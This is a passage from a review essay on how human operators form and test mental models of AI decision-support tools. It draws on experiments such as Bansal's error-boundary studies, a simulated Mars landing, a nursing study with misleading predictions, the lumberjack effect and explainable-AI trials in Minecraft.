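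One worker's record shows how she corrected her mental model of Marvin, an AI that erred on small circles. After a costly mistake, she began to override its verdict on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones, and lost more money. She then learned about the blue ones, made one more mistake on a red one, and from then on overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour. Until then her mental model had been too narrow, though it would have been too broad if she had distrusted Marvin on every small object.

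Workers scored higher when one combination of features described the errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also generally did better when the objects had fewer visible features. The third influence was consistency:

| Chance of error inside the boundary | Chance of error outside it | Share of workers who chose the best action |
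|---|---|---|
| 100%, 85% or 70% | 0% | Rose with practice, up to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

The payoffs may account for part of the result in the last row, which seems to suggest that people can't learn a boundary with errors on both sides. When Marvin sometimes erred outside the boundary, accepting its verdict there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never erred there. A worker who had learned the pattern could still decide that 1 cent was not worth the risk of losing 16. Bansal and colleagues inferred workers' beliefs from these choices instead of asking about them, so they can't tell whether workers who rejected Marvin's verdict hadn't learned the boundary or were avoiding the risk.

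They also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who tried and failed, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were. The scores also depended on both how much workers learned and how often Marvin erred. For a given number of features, scores rose when the boundary had more conditions, because a rule like "small, red and square" covers fewer objects than "small", so Marvin made fewer errors.

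Despite these problems, the main finding is plausible, and a later experiment with planted failures is consistent with it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, a 2021 paper from an American research programme on explainable AI, describes a battle game in which the AI stopped attacking under certain conditions, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the number of friendly units was odd. Participants who understood the condition were better at choosing when to use the AI, and could also lure enemies out of that quadrant to prevent the failure. There has been little follow-up on which kinds of error people can learn. As late as July 2026, the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) described comparisons of different error patterns as rare.

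Real error boundaries are rarely as simple as "small circles". Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI and its user may see different features of the same case, so an error that follows a regular pattern looks random to the user. If the hypothetical grid tool fails whenever one weather station reports late, and the operator's screen doesn't show report times, she is in the same position as the workers in the last row of the table.

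### Telling people how the AI works

Researchers can also give people a mental model and observe its effects. For *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), Narayanan and Feigh recruited 80 US residents online to manage disaster relief in a storm-struck city. One simulated AI agent suggested where to put food, and another suggested where to put a generator. Each agent also supplied a map that combined flooding with no-go areas. Each agent was right half the time. For half the participants, the two agents' maps always matched, and both were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. For the other half, the agents disagreed, so each wrong map came with a correct one for comparison. In each half, 20 of the 40 participants received instructions about the agents' inconsistency and its effect on the maps.

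When the maps matched, the instructions had no detectable effect on decision quality (p = 0.84). This is unsurprising, since nobody had a correct map to use when both were wrong. When the maps conflicted, the participants who knew nothing about the agents made better decisions on average. They opened the information sources more often and took longer, which Narayanan and Feigh interpret as vigilance. The informed participants were faster, agreed with the AI more often, and reported less mental demand and effort when the agents disagreed. The two groups did not differ in how appropriately they accepted and rejected suggestions.

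Narayanan and Feigh nevertheless conclude that an accurate mental model helps over time. The informed group's scores rose by about 1.0 point per task on a 100-point scale, a significant improvement, while the uninformed group's rose by about 0.6, which was not significant. But each estimate has a margin of 0.4 either way, so the difference is too small to show that the informed group learned faster. Narayanan and Feigh attribute the informed group's weak start to an "illusion of understanding". They confirmed that participants understood the task but report no test of what participants believed about the agents, so the informed group may also have understood the agents well and checked less.

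In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested people's beliefs about an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of such tools to write a cover letter with the assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5. Half watched a video on how to use it, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Participants then took a seven-item quiz. Three items covered the assistant's inner workings, such as whether it filters the language model's suggestions before showing them. The group that watched the longer video scored higher on those three, but worse on the statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI". Interviews confirmed that everyone knew it did, so people had probably overlooked the "not".

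The assistant was designed to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. The group that knew more about how it worked found it easier to use, but accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word and handed in letters that needed more corrections. Rismani and colleagues suggest that knowing more may have made people trust the assistant too much. The evidence for this is modest, because their eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite and the better-informed group had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), although a further analysis found no sign that the language difference explained the result. In any case, the quiz measured knowledge of how the assistant worked, such as the fact that a program filters its suggestions, and this doesn't help anyone find the spelling mistakes, as the task required.

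### Felt and tested understanding

The easiest way to assess an operator's mental model is to ask her how good it is. Explanation-satisfaction scales do roughly this by having her rate her agreement with statements such as "I understand how the tool arrives at its advice" or "The explanation was detailed enough." Her ratings show whether she likes the explanation, but she can be equally satisfied with a wrong one.

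People overrate their grasp of how things work, a tendency that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, their participants felt they understood objects like bicycles and zips until they had to explain them in detail, and their confidence then fell sharply. The same paper summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. Novices may be at greater risk of overrating their understanding. A study covered in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, found that people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

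A researcher can test for an illusion of understanding by asking an operator to rate their understanding of the tool from 1 to 7, explain its last recommendation in detail, predict its advice on ten new cases, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating falls from 6 to 3, much of the first rating rested on knowledge that the operator couldn't produce. The second rating may also be inaccurate, because a hard test can lead a competent operator to underrate their understanding. The researcher therefore needs to compare both ratings with the operator's test score.

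Studies of language-model assistants from 2025 and 2026 have found similar gaps, mostly in people's understanding of a subject that the AI helped them with. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 85 participants at European universities study an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle with one of four versions of an assistant. People who used the standard version rated their understanding highly but learned the least when tested. Perceived understanding was closest to tested understanding with a version called "future-self explanations", which drew on research about learners who explain material to themselves. This version also took more effort to use. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains in learning.

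In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people became more confident in their understanding of topics such as sleep after discussing them with a language model. When the researchers instructed the model to involve participants more in building the explanation, participants noticed the difference, but they did no better on questions with checkable answers than people who had talked to the ordinary version.

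These two experiments concern something like an operator's comprehension of the situation. A student can understand sleep without knowing when the language model is likely to be wrong about it. Hong and Roth's test concerns the AI itself, and the explanations helped people predict its answers. People are therefore sometimes right to feel better informed after an explanation, though a trivia question is very different from a grid under stress. None of these experiments tested professional operators.

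### Following a mental model as it changes

People have beliefs about an AI before they use it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) reports that in hypothetical scenarios people prefer human advice when the stakes are high and often prefer an algorithm for quantitative tasks. Experience then changes these beliefs in ways that depend on the feedback people get. In some well-known experiments, people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans on average. But those participants decided only once whether to rely on it and never learned how that decision affected their results. In more recent studies, with many decisions, people adjusted their reliance to their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall performance. Some did this without being told whether they or the AI had been right,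 apparently by checking the AI's advice on cases where they were sure of the answer.

An operator who checks the AI against cases she is sure of may overestimate it, because those cases are probably the easy ones and the AI may do much worse on the others. In a control room she may also never find out whether advice she rejected would have worked.

A single error can change people's beliefs about an AI too much. In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalised more widely from an AI's mistake than from a comparable human one, apparently because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. Other beliefs hardly change. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified view. For example, an operator who wrongly thinks the tool uses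 live data might blame each failure on a faulty sensor.

Few researchers have tracked operators' mental models over long periods. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, note that most research treats the decision-maker as fixed. They propose that feedback on performance teaches people where their own abilities and the AI's complement each other, while information about the AI's reasoning teaches them how it processes data. They did not test this conceptual framework. Steyvers and Kumar call for longer studies because it is unknown whether mental models of AI become more accurate with time.

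The methods differ in how well they could track such a change. Logs of accepted and rejected advice require no extra effort from the operator and show her behaviour case by case, as with the worker who learned about small circles. Statistical models can estimate the beliefs behind these choices. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), for example, adapts item response theory, a method used to analyse standardised tests. But Steyvers and Kumar warn that people may have no explicit mental model of the AI and simply repeat what has worked before. Such an operator would produce a good log and then fail when conditions changed.

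Prediction tests can detect changes in an operator's mental model, and a researcher can repeat them every month with fresh cases of similar difficulty. The researcher should withhold the correct answers until the study ends, because they would train the operators. Interviews and drawings are better suited to the beginning and end of a study, because explaining the tool can make an operator notice gaps in her knowledge, which she may then fill.

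An update to the AI can make an operator's accurate mental model wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper to the Marvin experiments, treats this as a design problem, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases where users have learned to trust the AI. Bansal and colleagues report that such an update can lower the joint performance of human and AI. A general prediction test would probably miss the problem, since the two versions agree on most cases. Researchers should instead choose cases where the versions differ and ask the operator what the tool will advise now.

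## Whether good performance shows good understanding

Good performance and good understanding are only loosely related. An operator whose AI is usually right can get excellent results while understanding very little. Most organisations already know how often their operators' decisions turn out right, but this figure can't replace tests of understanding, even though those tests require a simulator, carefully written questions and hours of the operators' time.

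### A model of joint accuracy

Suppose the hypothetical grid tool advises either "switch" or "continue", and the operator either accepts this advice or does the opposite. The tool is right with probability p. The operator accepts right advice with probability h and rejects wrong advice with probability d. Her final decision is right in both of these cases, so joint accuracy is

J = ph + (1 − p)d

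An operator who accepts all advice has h = 1 and d = 0, so her joint accuracy is p. A partly informed colleague might catch 60% of the wrong advice (d = 0.6) but, because of her doubts, also reject 5% of the right advice (h = 0.95).

| How often the AI is right | Blind acceptance | Partly informed operator |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 93.25% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 81% |

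Suppose one operator understands nothing about an AI's advice and always accepts it, while an informed operator accepts 95% of its correct advice and corrects 60% of its errors. If the AI is right with probability p, the first operator is also right with probability p, and the informed operator is right with probability 0.95p + 0.6(1 − p). They perform equally well when p = 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. Above that accuracy, the operator who understands nothing does slightly better, because the informed operator loses more by rejecting correct advice than she gains by catching errors. With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, the informed operator does better by 21 percentage points. In general, the break-even accuracy is d/(d + 1 − h), where h is the share of correct advice the informed operator accepts and d is the share of errors she corrects.

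This result depends on several assumptions. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision, but an operator who rejects the first of twenty strategies still has to find a better one. The model also leaves out the time the operator spends checking and gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, the break-even point rises from 92% to about 99%. Finally, the model keeps h and d fixed whatever the AI's accuracy, which is probably unrealistic. The errors that remain in a more accurate AI may be harder to spot, and an operator who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them.

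Even if all the assumptions hold, an organisation can't judge how much an operator understands from joint accuracy alone. A third operator might accept 98% of the right advice but catch only 3% of the wrong advice. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, her joint accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 93.25%, the same as that of the colleague who catches 60%. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, her joint accuracy would also fall to 60%, while her colleague's would fall to 81%.

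The organisation could distinguish them by counting accepted errors separately, but this AI makes only about five errors in a hundred decisions. Researchers therefore plant errors or vary the AI's quality. Since J = d + p(h − d), they can calculate h and d from results at two levels of p, as long as h and d stay constant.

A high d doesn't prove that the operator understands the AI, either. Someone who ignores the advice and gets 85% of cases right on her own has h = d = 0.85, so she catches more errors than the partly informed operator even though she knows nothing about the AI. Researchers still have to question her to find out why she rejected a piece of advice.

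### How closely awareness and performance go together

Bakdash (2021), a large meta-analysis of the correlation between situation awareness and task performance, combined 678 effects from 77 papers, which used ten measures of situation awareness. The mean correlation was 0.26, clearly above zero. But the plausible range for an individual effect ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with greater situation awareness may have performed slightly worse. None of the ten measures had a mean correlation much above about 0.3, which researchers usually call medium.

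With a correlation of 0.26, an individual operator's performance is a weak guide to her understanding. If both scores follow a normal distribution, an operator in the better-performing half of her group has about a 58% chance of also being in the better-informed half, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

Endsley's own review found a much higher correlation. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite its finding that situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies with objective measures, with a mean correlation of 0.46. That correlation would raise the chance in the example to about 65%.

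Critics attacked this figure when the review was available online, before it appeared in print in 2021. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley had selected results by their statistical significance. Endsley gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant, and half the score if the best one was nearly significant, then averaged only the correlations that had passed this filter.

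A paper can easily meet a criterion that requires only one significant correlation. The papers had a median of 24 participants and three correlations for each measure. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41% chance of finding a significant result, and three independent tests have a 79% chance of finding at least one. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten would get the same score as a paper in which all ten were significant.

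Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 correlations from 38 of the 46 papers, including the 124 that were not significant. The mean fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even this may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out the numbers for a total of 139 nonsignificant results. Bakdash and colleagues add that the review used the same "at least one" rule to assess sensitivity, so the high percentages for SAGAT's sensitivity should also be treated as somewhat too high.

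Endsley counters that awareness of one thing shouldn't predict every kind of performance. Knowing the line loads should help a grid operator prevent overloads, but there is no reason it should help her write a better handover note. Endsley and Sasangohar say that Bakdash's work ignores these logical links. They have a fair point, and an average over all pairs of measures probably does understate the correlation for the relevant pairs. But a reviewer has to decide which pairs are relevant before looking at the results, and Endsley's review used the results to decide which were relevant. Endsley and Sasangohar repeat the figure of 0.46 without answering this objection.

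*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, which is closer to the critics' view. The meta-analysis combined 265 effects from 87 studies, many of them about the causes of situation awareness. "Moderate" is a loose label, but an association of this size is too weak for performance to replace a test of awareness.

The true link may be stronger than these averages suggest, partly because short tests are noisy and noise weakens correlations. If only 60% of the variation in awareness scores reflected real differences between people, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.34. The usual correlation coefficient also measures only how well a straight line fits the data, and the link may be curved. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka,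 Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports a curvilinear relationship between awareness and performance. Still, even with a correlation of 0.4, an organisation could infer little about what a particular operator knew from that operator's performance.

These figures concern situation awareness in general, not work with an AI adviser. The link between awareness and performance may well be weaker with an AI adviser, because accurate advice lets a badly informed operator perform well. Experiments that vary the quality of the advice can test this.

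### A simulated Mars landing

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, ran such an experiment in two phases, each with 90 US adults recruited online. The participants, all novices, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should land on a proposed trajectory or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" also gave verdicts, all of which the researchers had scripted.

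Some participants went straight to six charts of the trajectory, which showed measures such as the heating rate and had shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Others first saw the landing conditions, which were the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the entry angle. A third group saw these conditions and also had to answer a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone made a first decision, saw the computer's verdict, and then made a final decision. After six practice rounds, those who had performed well enough went on to ten landings that counted.

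In the first phase the computer was always right, so an answer that matched its verdict was correct. Before seeing the verdict, participants who had not seen the conditions matched it in roughly 60 to 85% of cases, and those who had seen them in roughly 80 to 95%, a significant difference. This difference disappeared in the final decisions, where all groups matched the computer in around 90% of cases, because those who had not seen the conditions had changed many of their answers to agree with it. All the groups would therefore have seemed equally good at judging a landing if only their final decisions had been measured.

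In the second phase, the computer was right in 60% of cases and failed in particular weather conditions, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. Those who saw the conditions accepted significantly fewer of its wrong verdicts (p = 0.0006). The best-informed group still accepted about 40% of them, even though the researchers had designed the errors to be detectable by novices. When the computer was right, agreement tended to rise towards 100% as people saw more of the context. The best-informed participants were therefore fairly similar to the partly informed operator in the model, who catches 60% of the errors and accepts nearly all the correct advice.

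The overall rate of agreement with the computer did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), so measuring only that rate would have missed this result. People who saw the conditions agreed somewhat more when the computer was right and less when it was wrong, and the two changes partly cancelled out. The groups' ratings of their trust in the computer's capabilities did not differ significantly either.

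Srivastava and colleagues conclude that showing people the context improves joint performance however accurate the AI is. Their results support this only for the unreliable AI. With the perfect AI, the context improved people's first decisions but had no detectable effect on their final ones. Participants who also had to grade each of the six charts as good, bad or maybe did not make significantly better decisions in either phase, although they tended to report more mental demand.

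It is less clear what the participants understood. Srivastava and colleagues used agreement with the computer as a measure of shared situation awareness, and took 60% agreement as the ideal in the second phase. But someone who agreed at random in 60% of cases would also meet this ideal, but be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The researchers acknowledge that they could not directly measure awareness in the participants who never saw the conditions. Participants who did see the conditions may have recognised a dangerous landing from the weather map without learning anything about the computer.

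### Nurses and misleading predictions

A larger experiment at Ohio State University used people with clinical training: 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), from TDAI, a data analytics institute at the university, counts it among the largest human-subject experiments in the area. The researchers built the AI tools for the study to represent applications now used in health care, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

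Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each on a scale up to 10. The display always showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no help from the AI
- a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
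- both the percentage and the annotations

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants performed 53 to 67% better than without help when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performing well meant being more concerned about the emergency patients than about the others.

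A drop can exceed 100% because the researchers measured it relative to how well participants separated the two kinds of patient without AI. Suppose that unaided nurses give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. A 100% drop would close that gap, and a 120% drop would change it to −0.8, so the nurses would be slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

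The AI did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. Nurses misjudged the same cases once they saw a misleading prediction, although in principle they should have been able to correct the AI. In the model above, an operator's ability to catch errors is fixed, but here the wrong advice seems to have impaired it.

The annotations made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. This is an inference from their performance, and neither account of the study mentions asking them what they believed about the AI. AI Frontiers attributes the result to a change in how nurses think when AI assists them, and rules out lack of effort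 or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. The concern ratings are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

The study's results also show how an average can hide dangerous failures. The midpoints of its two ranges are a gain of 60% with the best predictions and a loss of 108% with the worst. If a tool gave one of its best predictions in nine cases out of ten and one of its worst in the tenth, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about +43%. A hospital that looked only at this average would be pleased with the tool, even though its nurses could no longer tell which patients were in danger whenever the tool was badly wrong.

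The researchers' remedy is joint activity testing, a method they have developed since 2020. People and the AI work together on increasingly difficult cases, and the researchers report results separately for cases the AI handles well, moderately and badly. For the grid tool, the cases might include ordinary days, days when the forecast misses the fog, and days when it also leaves out a line that is down for maintenance. If the operators did much worse on the last kind of day than on the first, that would mean their good results had depended on the tool. No set of cases can cover everything that might go wrong, so the researchers recommend helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures rather than just patching each one found in testing.

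This seems a much better test than an average, but it still measures performance, not understanding. An operator might do well on the foggy days because she knows the tool uses last evening's forecast, or because she always prefers to leave the couplers closed. A freeze probe or a prediction test on the same cases could distinguish these two explanations.

Morey, Rayo and Woods have a stake in the method, and they concede that it is slow, expensive and dependent on expertise. Most participants in the nursing experiment were students, and they rated old cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a real ward could often check the patient or ask a colleague. According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. If so, licensed nurses may not do much better than students, but the experiment included only 12, which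 is too few to settle the question.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The nurses made mistakes within ten cases, but problems can also develop more slowly when automation works well for a long time. Its operators get less practice, pay less attention and lose track of the situation, so they perform badly when it fails and they have to take over. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

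Changing h and d in the model shows how joint accuracy can rise while an operator gets worse at catching errors. Suppose her tool is right 90% of the time, and she accepts 95% of its right advice (h = 0.95) and catches 60% of its errors (d = 0.6). Joint accuracy is 91.5%. The tool then improves to 97%, and after a year of good advice she accepts nearly everything, with h = 0.99 and d = 0.1. Joint accuracy rises to about 96%. Then an unusual storm cuts the tool's accuracy to 60%. She is now right in only 63% of cases, compared with 81% if she had kept her old habits.

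The main evidence for this trade-off comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, 2013), which pooled 18 studies that varied the degree of automation, roughly how much of the work the machine does. Each study measured routine performance, along with performance when the automation unexpectedly failed, situation awareness before the failure, or both. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

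For example, a system that helps surgeons navigate inside the body can make them faster and more accurate while it works. The lumberjack effect predicts that if the system fails, surgeons' performance will drop more with a highly automated version than with a less automated one.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about experienced professionals, because hardly any studies had tested real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that its results apply there. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and are wary of using experimental data to predict how people will perform with them. Their 2019 study tested trained operators in a realistic nuclear control-room scenario. Crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, under one manual condition and three degrees of automation. With more automation,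 performance after a failure did not get significantly worse, and scores on the researchers' measure of situation awareness improved.

An earlier study by Calhoun and colleagues (2009), in which people planned routes for unmanned aircraft, also conflicted with the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

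*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), defends the model. It argues that the nuclear study never tested the trade-off, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. This is probably the most damaging objection, since a working support system may well help people deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a decline.

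Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Knowing that it matters is largely part of her mental model, and only knowing whether it is open is awareness of the present situation. Their other argument is weaker. They want to give more weight to the operators' own ratings, which suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop, but self-ratings are poor evidence of awareness.

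Wickens and colleagues are defending their own model, but they call it an open question whether the effect holds in complex real work. The 18 studies also predate current AI. The nursing experiment found a similar pattern, in which performance improved when the AI was right and worsened when it was wrong. But participants saw only ten cases, so lost practice can't explain that result.

Operators may get more practice with decision support than with full automation, because they still make each decision. But an operator who confirms every recommendation without thinking about it gets about as little practice as someone watching an autopilot.

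### When understanding may not be worth its cost

Helping operators understand an AI's outputs takes training, screen space and the operators' attention, and sometimes it isn't worth it. In the first phase of the Mars experiment, participants who never saw the conditions made final decisions about as good as everyone else's, with less effort. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an opaque AI can give satisfactory results if the problem is simple and well defined. Explanations also take time to read, and in at least one experiment they slowed experts down.

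Medicine offers some support for this view. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, covers 87 studies that compared people working alone with people working with AI, and 76 of the studies reported positive outcomes. In one, AI support for detecting bleeding in the brain worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. It is unlikely that the clinicians in all 76 studies understood the AI in detail. But a count of positive studies doesn't show how large the benefits were or what happened when the AI was wrong, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

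Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations in a shift and 98% of them are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 4 mistakes. A partly informed operator who spends two minutes checking each one needs nearly seven hours. She catches 2.4 of the 4 errors on average, but also rejects about 10 of the 196 right recommendations, and so makes about 11 mistakes. Even if her time didn't matter, checking would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did at least four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. She should probably accept advice on the order in which to file routine reports without checking it.

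This calculation changes if she has learned that all the tool's errors occur among the 20 recommendations that rely on a late forecast. She then checks only those, which takes 40 minutes. She still catches 2.4 of the 4 errors but rejects only about one of the 16 correct recommendations in that group, so her total falls to about 2.4 mistakes. Checking can therefore be worthwhile when she knows where the tool fails, even if checking every recommendation would not be.

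Blind acceptance also requires someone to notice when the tool stops being reliable. Engineers can do this instead of the operator, by comparing forecast line loads with the actual ones every day and withdrawing the tool when the gap grows. Daily checks may be enough for advice that only affects redispatch costs, because the engineers can correct the problem by the next day. They are too slow for a congested line in a storm, when the operator may have twenty minutes to find out that the advice is wrong.

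## Experiments on explanations

An operator could use an explanation to work out how an AI behaves or to check whether a particular piece of advice is right. Experiments have shown that explanations can make people better at predicting what an AI will do, at least when the AI follows a few simple rules. There is much less evidence that explanations help people catch an AI's errors, and in one large series of experiments, seeing how a model worked often made people worse at catching them.

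### What an explanation can tell an operator

The hypothetical grid tool from earlier advises either "switch" or "continue". Its designers could explain a "switch" in at least four ways:

| Content of the explanation | Example | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that counted | "The load on line 4 counted most, then the solar forecast." | Comprehension, in part |
| The rule that fired | "The tool advises 'switch' if one failure would overload another line." | Comprehension, and projection if she applies the rule to other cases |
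| What would change the output | "With 8% less load on line 4, the advice would be 'continue'." | Projection for cases close to this one |
| Similar past cases | "On 3 June the loads were much the same, and switching removed the overload." | Comprehension of the situation, and projection if the cases include the tool's failures |

A list of inputs is a poor basis for predicting a system's advice, because it doesn't show the operator how far an input such as load would have to fall before the advice changed. A statement of what would change the advice gives that figure, but only for one input in one case. The system's rule covers every case, but the operator has to work out what it implies.

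The rule is a global explanation, which describes how a system behaves in general. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) draws this distinction and points out a weakness of local explanations for complex models. LIME, a prominent method, explains one output by fitting a much simpler model to the complex model's behaviour around that case. The simple model may misrepresent the complex one, and a small change in the inputs can produce a very different explanation.

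### A robot partner in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used freeze probes to test how explanations affect each level of situation awareness. In the video game Minecraft, a player and a simulated robot had to produce a house from 89 pieces. Both could gather wood and stone, but only the player could build. The robot acted on its own and gave the player no advice, so it was a teammate rather than a decision-support system.

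The robot chose its actions with two small decision trees, which are flow charts of questions about the state of the game. One inferred what the player was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study to make the robot cooperative.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. One gave no explanation. Another showed a short status message with the outputs of the trees, such as the robot's current action. The third showed the trees themselves, with the active branches highlighted. Everyone could also see the game from both the player's and the robot's points of view. The freezes came every two minutes, each with three multiple-choice questions per level.

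The perception questions asked, for example, how much wood was in the shared chest. Neither explanation improved these answers, probably because the two views of the game already showed what people needed. Both explanations improved answers to the comprehension questions, such as whether the robot considered the amount of wood in the chest when making a decision. According to Paleja and colleagues' supplement, the tree improved these answers significantly more than the status message did. The projection questions asked what the robot would do next, or what the player should do to get it to chop wood. Only the tree improved these answers compared with no explanation.

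The comprehension result is weaker evidence of understanding than the projection result. The tree displayed every feature that the robot considered, so someone could answer the question about the chest by remembering a label. Many of the comprehension questions were also true-or-false, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. The projection questions required people to apply the tree to a situation. They resemble the forward simulation and backward reasoning that Sanneman and Shah had proposed. But each tree had only four possible endings, and few real AI systems have a complete description that fits in the corner of a screen.

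For the second study, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people aged 18 to 23 who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each first built the house alone, then built it three times with the robot, once under each condition. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, although the program was always the same. They measured how long it took to finish the house.

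The researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how fast they had built alone. The novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation or with the trees, and the trees did not help them. The experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's inference about the player as well as its choice of action.

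Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew roughly what to expect from a cooperative robot, so the effort of reading the display outweighed what they learned from it. They blame the trees' mental demands for the novices' results. Both accounts are plausible, but workload ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions, which is some evidence against overload. The groups were also small, and the researchers formed them only after seeing the data. The finding that experts do worse with explanations therefore needs a replication in which the groups are fixed in advance.

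The second study also had no freeze probes, because the researchers did not want to interrupt the players. They assumed that each explanation gave players the same awareness it had given spectators in the first study, but a player busy building may hardly look at a tree. Since the robot was always cooperative, neither study tested whether an explanation helps people notice that an AI is wrong.

Players as a whole rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, even though the trees sped up neither group. A company that asked its operators which version they preferred would probably have chosen the trees.

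### Useful explanations and popular ones

In the Minecraft study, people preferred an explanation that didn't help them work faster. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, found a similar mismatch between how people rated explanations and how accurately they predicted a system's behavior. They recruited 231 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do on a three-lane highway. The car is a sequential system because each of its decisions affects the next, and its policy is the full set of rules it uses to choose.

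The car's policy came from a collection of trees that people had specified. Each participant received it in one of four formats: the tree itself, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short computer program. All four formats contained the same information, so any difference in results came from the presentation.

Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next few actions, then did the same tasks again with the explanation. They also rated their confidence in each prediction, which the researchers converted to a number *c* between 0.2 and 1. With δ as +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, the score was

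score = Σ cδ (with the explanation) − Σ cδ (without it)

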